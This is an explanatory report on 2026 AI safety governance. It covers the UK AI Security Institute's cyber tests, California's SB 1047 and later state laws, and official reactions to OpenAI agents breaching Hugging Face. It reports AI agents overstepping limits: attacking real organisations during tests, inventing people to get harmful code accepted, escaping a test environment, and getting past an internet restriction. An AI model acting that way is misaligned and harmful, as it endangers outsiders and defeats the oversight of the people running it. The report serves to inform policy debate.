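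The institute chose the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that its staff had spent five months building, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median successful run by the newest model cost $168, compared with $429 for its predecessor.

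In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that an important set-up error gave the models more initial access to the internal systems than the institute had intended, though no passwords. Nobody was defending the simulated network either, so the result does not prove that a criminal with the public version could break into a well-run company. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than its tests revealed.

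The prime minister, Andy Burnham, saw the findings before he warned a parliamentary committee about AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute published them the next day, two weeks after OpenAI began selling the model. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter safeguards and users had to pass further checks to get wider access.

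Britain's institute can tell a developer what is wrong with a model, and a minister told Parliament in March that its tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The developer decides whether to fix them, so a bad result leads at most to a technical fix inside the company. The government itself responded to the Zero Energy result by advising potential targets of attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to take old systems offline.

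### What else the testers have found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, for fear that people would use it to attack computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings within six days. The model completed The Last Ones, a simulation with a complicated route that its designers already knew. About eight months later, models solved Zero Energy, a harder simulation (Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* compares the two).

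The institute's first report on frontier AI trends also covered biology and chemistry. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them.

Such results also indicate what models outside any company's control will soon be able to do. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers can examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but they can download it only when everyone else can.

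In July the institute warned that cheap evaluations can underestimate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails after an hour might succeed after fifteen. This is a particular problem for the American centre, since a poorly funded tester may report in good faith that a dangerous model is safe.

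### When the institute's own agents attacked strangers

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Britain's AI Security Institute ran into a similar problem. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet without being asked.

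Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs involving Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 involving GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how either model behaves elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the volunteer in charge, who refused. The institute found no real harm, but admitted that in several cases avoiding it had depended on somebody being alert.

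The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the companies' safeguards, as testers commonly do. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. No one was watching the runs live. General security monitoring caught the problem on 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

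The institute also blamed the models' persistence. Some runs had a faulty instruction that made the task seem impossible without exceeding the agent's limits, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction. Public testers were therefore relying on the companies' own alignment work, which they were supposed to be checking.

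Critics of the misalignment framing could cite the incident in their favour, since better containment would have prevented it whatever the models' goals were. The institute's own remedies are mostly containment measures. It now requires staff to justify any internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It kept the internet off when it tested the Astra models on Zero Energy. It also planned an independent review by METR, which had investigated OpenAI.

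### When Washington asked companies to wait

In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that he still had early access to some of the most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra.

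The news came at an awkward time for Burnham, who was in New York that week promoting the institute for a leading role in AI safety (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Access resumed after 17 days, but the episode showed that either a company or a foreign government can cut off the British government's access to a model. Only new legislation would give Britain a right to that access, and enforcing it against an American company that kept a model out of the country would be difficult.

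Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the institute to depend less on tests before release. The institute already gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. They suggest it could also help set standards for private testing firms, which an existing British accreditation body would certify. This would increase the number of competent testers outside the frontier developers, although the testing firms would also need access to models.

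### What a legal right to test adds

The AI Act backs the EU AI Office's evaluations with fines, so the office doesn't have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. It can evaluate a model if the company's documents leave doubt about compliance or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, and it can appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give access, including to source code if necessary. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

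These are the strongest powers any of the three bodies has, but they mostly apply at a later stage than the British tests. The Act covers models that companies offer on the European market and generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. European officials could open an inquiry into GPT-6.2 Astra over the Zero Energy result if OpenAI sells the model in Europe. They could do little about Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, or about a model that broke into another company's systems during its developer's own tests.

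The office must also find people able to use its powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers and policy officials, and that year the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. By December 2026 the office had held its evaluation powers for only four months, so it was too early to tell whether it would use them against a large American company.

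CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has no power to stop a model. But in June its parent, the Commerce Department, took two of Anthropic's models offline with an order of doubtful legality. Other parts of the government can therefore act on what testers find, but they have no published standard to follow.

### Public capacity or the companies' idea of safety

Government AI safety institutes are some of the best evidence against the claim that concern about misalignment leaves the remedies to AI companies. They employ public servants, choose their own tests and publish results that embarrass developers. Licensing and audits would need the same expertise in testing AI, which a government can't build in the month after a law passes.

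Critics think the institutes have instead brought the companies' idea of safety into government. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made this argument weeks after the Bletchley summit, in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He complained that the summit favoured hypothetical catastrophes over documented harms and left out the people AI was already hurting. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thought that tests of the model alone reveal little about safety. He also thought that certifying models would mainly help companies keep their products secret.

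His example is the Peanut Corporation of America, which had a certificate but sold contaminated peanuts. When a batch tested positive for salmonella, the company's chief executive had staff test it again until the result was negative. An independent tester prevents this, since OpenAI could not rerun Zero Energy until its model looked harmless. But a company that is allowed to withhold its model can avoid a bad result without retesting.

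McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, make a milder version of the argument. Safety engineers usually assess a product for the setting where it will be used. A humanoid robot in a care home has to be gentle with frail residents, while in a factory the main concern may be whether maintenance staff can switch it off. Work on frontier models mostly assesses what a model can do, regardless of where it is used. McDermid and colleagues want specialists in the two approaches to learn from each other.

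The institutes mostly do what McDermid and colleagues call upstream work, on the model itself, which suits some dangers better than others. It is useful to know that a model can break into a hardened network, whoever uses it, but a hacking test would not have caught GPT-4o flattering its users. The British institute also studies how AI influences people's opinions and how society can cope with AI, so its work is broader than its best-known tests suggest. But its 2025 decision to leave out bias fits the critics' complaint that some harms are pushed aside.

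It is less clear that the misalignment framing explains why governments test models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the dangers the American centre should concentrate on, and these are chiefly matters of misuse. A government worried about spies and terrorists has enough reason to test models without the misalignment framing.

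Britain spends public money on alignment itself. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project and put the project's total funding at £27 million. The money goes to researchers outside the institute, which counts against the claim that the misalignment framing draws research into frontier companies, although the sum is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone spent on AI safety in 2025. Some of the money is private, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the project's backers. The companies can also use whatever the researchers discover, so taxpayers are partly paying to fix private products.

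The institutes' positions on regulation fit poorly with the claim that describing AI risk as misalignment steers remedies toward fixes inside companies. The American centre, which concentrates on misuse, has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The British institute works on alignment and control, and in November it wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he cited the letter when he called for the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on principles that include independent verification of AI development. The two governments differ in many other ways, but here the institute more concerned with misalignment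 strengthened the argument for outside limits on AI companies.

Britain also offers a possible example of crowding out. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models, and ministers said they would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. In late 2026 the institute still had no legal power to require testing. A voluntary arrangement that worked well may have made the law seem less urgent, much as the offer of a green energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax. Ministers also wanted investment from American technology companies and good relations with Trump, and either would have been reason enough to delay.

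## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California got further than Britain in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Safety advocates had co-sponsored the bill, so it is good evidence of what people who fear catastrophic AI ask for when a legislature will listen. California, New York and Illinois have since passed weaker laws on the same subject, and comparing them with SB 1047 shows which limits from outside the companies legislators gave up.

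### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train such a model further.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which had three main forms. The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The third was harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Only the third is mainly about misalignment. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

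SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which is much the same as a safety framework. The shutdown had to stop training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

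Other clauses gave outsiders a role in oversight. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and from 2027 a state agency would have set rules for the audits. A Board of Frontier Models, whose nine members could have no financial interest in the companies, would have approved the agency's rules. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident. Incidents included a model doing things no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so the clause might have covered the Hugging Face breach. Employees could have reported a dangerous model to the state even if their employer had broken no law. Data centres would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

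The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law for penalties, damages and court orders. If a violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. Injured people would have kept their existing rights to sue but gained no new ones.

| Kind of clause | What it covered | Who would have settled the details |
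|---|---|---|
| In-house work required by law | Security, means of shutdown, tests before release | The developer |
| Mixture | Safety protocol, ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | The developer first, then a judge or jury if the attorney general sued |
| External constraint | Audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, checks on data-centre customers, penalties | The statute, a state agency and the courts |
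| Public investment | A plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | A group drawn from universities, unions and others |

Much of the bill depended on the companies' own work. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Mowshowitz, who regretted the veto, wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

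But a developer could not have satisfied the law by writing a weak protocol and following it. It would have had a duty to take reasonable care, and a court deciding whether it had done so could have considered how good the protocol was and whether competitors had better ones. The mixed clauses were therefore stricter than they look, because a court outside the company would have made the final decision on whether its safety work was adequate.

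### Who supported it and who opposed it

Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, a youth group called Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which also campaigns against monopolies. An organisation worried about extinction and one worried about corporate power therefore backed the same text, which combined safety duties with public computing. The two causes can evidently work together, although safety organisations' proposals rarely mention competition.

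Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. LeCun, then at Meta, opposed it. He and Andrew Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, also opposed the bill, saying it would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024).

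Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill too. OpenAI argued that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", as quoted by the law firm Linklaters. OpenAI said Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Several Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, including Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act two years later.

Some employees disagreed with their companies. In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, had endorsed the bill in August.

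Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it, the opposite of what we would expect if worry about misalignment made people content with fixes inside companies. Commercial interest can't fully explain who supported the bill, because Musk and many of the employees who backed it stood to gain from looser rules. Those employees were a small minority of their companies' staff, though, so their letter doesn't show what most people in the industry thought.

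### The August amendments

SB 1047 was originally much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. Developers would have had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general could have sought penalties for unsafe practices before they caused any harm.

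In July Anthropic told legislators it would support the bill only if they changed it. The company wanted the law to focus on holding developers responsible for catastrophes and give officials less power to dictate precautions beforehand. It also objected to the new oversight body. Developers of open models complained that they might be held responsible for versions of their models that other people had altered.

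The Assembly's appropriations committee agreed to amendments in mid-August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions dated 19 and 22 August. Legislators removed the oversight body and kept only the smaller Board of Frontier Models. They replaced the threat of perjury charges with civil penalties and limited most of the large penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Developers would have to take reasonable care instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million altering somebody else's model would not count as its developer, which partly addressed the complaint about open models.

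After these concessions, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. According to a wiki article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day.

This episode is some of the best evidence for the critics, because Anthropic, the frontier developer that talked most about catastrophic risk, had asked legislators to weaken the outside enforcement. Its argument was respectable, since nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, quotes the company's view from March 2024 that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today"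 for outside testing. It also quotes Amodei's essay of June 2026, which asked for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory tests and a power to block releases. He feared misalignment about as much in both years, but he seems to have changed his mind about how close the danger was and how well people could test for it.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for regulation. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that penalties for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored the setting in which people used a system, and would apply strict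 standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

The objection about settings is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model, and to what LeCun and Ng had said about regulating uses. The objection about size is different, because someone who warns that a small model may be more dangerous than a large one still thinks the danger lies in the model and disagrees only about how to tell which models are dangerous.

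Newsom had a point about size. Four months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, which was trained with about a twenty-fifth of the compute in the bill's threshold and performed nearly as well as the best American models on many reasoning tests. The bill let a state agency lower the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost requirement, so the agency could not have brought a cheaper model under the law, however dangerous it was.

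The argument that risk depends on the setting where AI is used fits the harms in SB 1047 less well. An AI system that sorts job applications is risky because an employer uses it to make decisions about people's lives, so it makes sense to regulate that use. But somebody who wants to make a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot for help, whatever its developer meant it for, and a model that escapes during testing has no users yet to regulate. SB 1047 would still have required the developer of a large, harmless model to test it, write a protocol and pay for an audit, but these would have cost little next to the $100 million the developer must have spent on training.

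Newsom wanted a later bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings, according to Fortune, and asked a group of researchers led by Li to propose new safeguards. Yet the law he signed a year later covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the setting. Unless he changed his mind, the size threshold can't have been a decisive objection to SB 1047. The new law differed mainly in having far fewer external constraints, which suggests that these were the larger obstacle. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

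Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. Although Wiener is the legislator most closely associated with fear of catastrophic AI, he described his bill in terms that a critic of the misalignment framing could have used.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audits

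Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the bill drew on recommendations from the group he had appointed. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called it the "weaker sequel".

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. They must also send that office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. Few other rules cover internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law extends whistleblower protections and calls for a plan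 for the public computing cluster.

A developer that violates SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Under SB 1047, a harmful first violation could have brought a $10 million penalty even for the cheapest covered model. SB 53 also has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of dangerous models. An early version of the bill required yearly audits, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

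Anthropic supported SB 53, and its co-founder Jack Clark said it would give people better data about AI systems and the companies that build them. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, according to Fortune (2025).

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to be more like California's law. They dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

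Illinois went a little further. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, complaining that Congress and the president were unwilling to pass anything similar (WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the Illinois law very similar to the other two, except that it is the first to require outside audits. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the audits start in 2028, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and carry the same maximum penalties as New York's law. The penalty for a first violation would therefore be no more than 0.2% of yearly revenue, even for the smallest of these companies.

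The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures and assess the company's internal controls. The state's attorney general can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. But like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, this one mainly tests whether a developer follows its own framework. SB 1047 had the same kind of audit but also imposed a duty of reasonable care.

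OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which had a similar audit requirement, two years earlier. The Illinois bill's milder penalties may explain the change, and so may OpenAI's wish for uniform rules across the country.

### California's voluntary audits

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills on audits. One of them, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not have financial ties that would impair their independence or negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing.

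SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, requires a state agency to approve "independent verification organisations" that can assess the risks of AI systems. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one. A company that does may pay it market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Companies would have liked that protection, but the final law only lets a court consider an audit as evidence. As late as July, the bill also included a seven-member commission to write safety standards. Some companies disliked the commission, and legislators removed it after the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI.

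Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bills. Newsom signed them the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his public warning. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes the senator on "real threats to humanity" while describing his framework as voluntary.

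The critics would predict this combination of alarm about AI, a voluntary remedy and the companies' approval. But the timing weakens the example. The Senate approved the final text on 30 August, before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have shaped the bill, though it gave Newsom and McNerney a dramatic week to announce it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) |
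|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Penalties of up to 10% of compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Penalties of up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No new liability for developers |
| Audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop its models | None | None | None | None |
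| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Within 72 hours | Required | None |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The reporting requirements survived best, probably because they cost little and leave every decision about the model with the company. Audit requirements disappeared and then partly returned. Nothing replaced the ban on release or the shutdown requirement, and the remaining liability is too small to matter much to a company with $500 million in revenue.

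### The election money

The dispute moved into election campaigns in August 2025, when a group called Leading the Future announced it had more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had campaigned against SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted one national policy instead of different state laws. Meta set up its own groups and put tens of millions of dollars into state politics.

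Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Some of the ads against him attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities. These ads are better evidence of what the donors thought would hurt him than of how voters feel about regulating AI.

Safety advocates had money too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Those safeguards would also apply to Anthropic. The donation was a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with.

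The opposition spending fits badly with the idea that talk of catastrophic AI serves the industry, since investors with billions of dollars at stake spent money to defeat politicians who took that danger seriously. Anthropic's gift fits the idea better. A developer that helps elect legislators who write safety laws may influence what those laws contain, and the laws Anthropic has supported so far start from documents it already publishes.

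### Evidence for and against the three claims

SB 1047 is a weak test of the research claim because it included no funding for alignment research. It would have helped outsiders somewhat, through records that let them repeat the companies' safety tests and a plan for a public computing cluster. SB 53 kept the plan for the cluster, which costs far less than building it.

Legislators who feared catastrophe first proposed a new state regulator, penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, and a ban on dangerous releases. Opponents, most of whom thought the fear exaggerated, then removed these provisions or persuaded governors to block them, leaving the companies' own frameworks and a duty to report incidents. The critics' claim about rules describes the outcome accurately, but the misalignment framing pushed the first drafts toward government enforcement. Anthropic is the exception,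 because it shared the fear but still asked for less enforcement.

If the misalignment framing explains why outside checks disappear, those checks should survive more often in California bills about other harms, such as discrimination or child safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several such bills: SB 243 on companion chatbots, SB 503 on biased AI in health care, and AB 1064, which would have protected children from harmful chatbots. Each lost a requirement for independent audits that was in an earlier version, as SB 53 did. By July 2026, California had not enacted any bill with such a requirement, whatever harm it addressed.

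The committee thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who could carry out an audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent. It based this on a letter in which industry groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Those groups were opposing a bill and had reason to stress the difficulty. Even so, AB 1405 and SB 813 address that gap, so the voluntary laws of 2026 could make a compulsory audit easier to pass later. They could also let legislators feel they have already dealt with auditing.

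California's record counts against the crowding-out claim, since concern about catastrophe did not stop legislators from addressing chatbots and deepfakes. In his SB 1047 veto message, Newsom mentioned more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The legislature later passed SB 243, on chatbots, in the same session as SB 53.

### What one state cannot settle

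California is an unusual test case because its economy depends on the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated. OpenAI's warning about losing talent would have worried a governor of Ohio much less. Legislators elsewhere have mostly copied California, so New York and Illinois are not really independent tests. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), which gives their laws influence but also makes those laws an obvious target for replacement by a single federal rule.

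States also can't sign treaties, control chip exports or cap training runs around the world, so the lack of a compute cap in Wiener's bills isn't evidence that safety advocates didn't want one. Newsom might also have vetoed a bill that had the same clauses but described the danger as corporate negligence, and there is no way to test this.

It is also too early to judge the weaker laws. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, and California has until 2029 to open its register of auditors. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it, would stop all three states from imposing new audit and reporting duties for catastrophic risk before then.

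## Which remedies followed the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI said a research model it had never meant to release was mainly responsible.

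Companies and officials then reacted to the breach at the same time, so their reactions are a useful test of the claims that the misalignment framing shapes rules and crowds out other remedies.

### What the companies changed

No regulator ordered any of these steps:

- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. It had found this by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents*.
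- 7 August: OpenAI paused internal work on its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work fell short of stricter controls.
- 18 August: OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training, the kind that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and Axios reported that it would rewrite its safety rules.
- By 10 September: OpenAI had published a report on the breach, in which it admitted missing several warning signs.
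- By 25 September: OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models could use outside tools. One reason was an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access.
- 28 September: The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

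These steps came faster than any law could have, and some must have been expensive. But the 20 September incident happened after OpenAI tightened its controls in August, so the first round of in-house fixes was not enough.

OpenAI also decided how far its remedies would go. In its safety framework, it promises to "halt further development" of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts thought the breach showed OpenAI's models had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether they had. In November, OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model but had no power to block its sale.

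Most of the steps delayed a model or limited what it could reach, and few were alignment research. Some security specialists wanted such steps, including Sridhar Iyer of the company Versa, who told Fortune that security controls "must remain external to the model". An OpenAI spokesman mentioned both stronger alignment practices and stronger security.

### What officials did

The outside responses make a longer list:

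- 23 July: Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917.
- 3 August: Fifteen Republican state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI. They told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them responsibly.
- 9 September: Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with a deadline of 1 October. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.
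- 9 September: Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the standards agency NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
- 10 September: WSHU's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that Connecticut would join several other states in investigating OpenAI.
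- 23 September: Twenty-six attorneys general, led by New York's Letitia James, asked Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems. They argued that agents escaping from tests showed the industry could not police itself.
- 30 September: The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over harm to consumers. It sent the two companies subpoenas on 14 October.

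By early December, none of these measures had put a new legal limit on training or testing. The companies' own measures took effect within weeks, while those from outside were still bills, letters and investigations. Critics can fairly say that in practice the remedy stayed inside the companies.

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) calls the Senate investigation a mild concession to public opposition. House members had asked OpenAI for its internal logs by 24 August, and the company supplied some of them a week late. OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the breach, but Representative Greg Casar complained that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for publishing the records.

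The attorneys general, Hawley and the FTC had to rely on what OpenAI gave them or on general consumer law. Hawley accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR's review did not establish when the company found out. The reviewers also could not question the model behind 95% of the attack activity.

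### How officials described the fault

If the misalignment framing leads people toward in-house fixes, we would expect officials who talked about rogue machines to have asked for less outside intervention than officials who blamed the company.

| Who | Main description of the fault | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran | Powerful systems can escape human control | A compulsory means of shutdown, and federal power to order its use |
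| Gottheimer and Lawler | AI systems can attack without people noticing | Federal guidelines on tracking and controlling agents |
| Hawley | Agents went rogue, and OpenAI recklessly carried on | Answers and internal records |
| Fifteen attorneys general | OpenAI ran a dangerous test without reasonable controls | Preserved records, protection for whistleblowers, an end to such tests for now |
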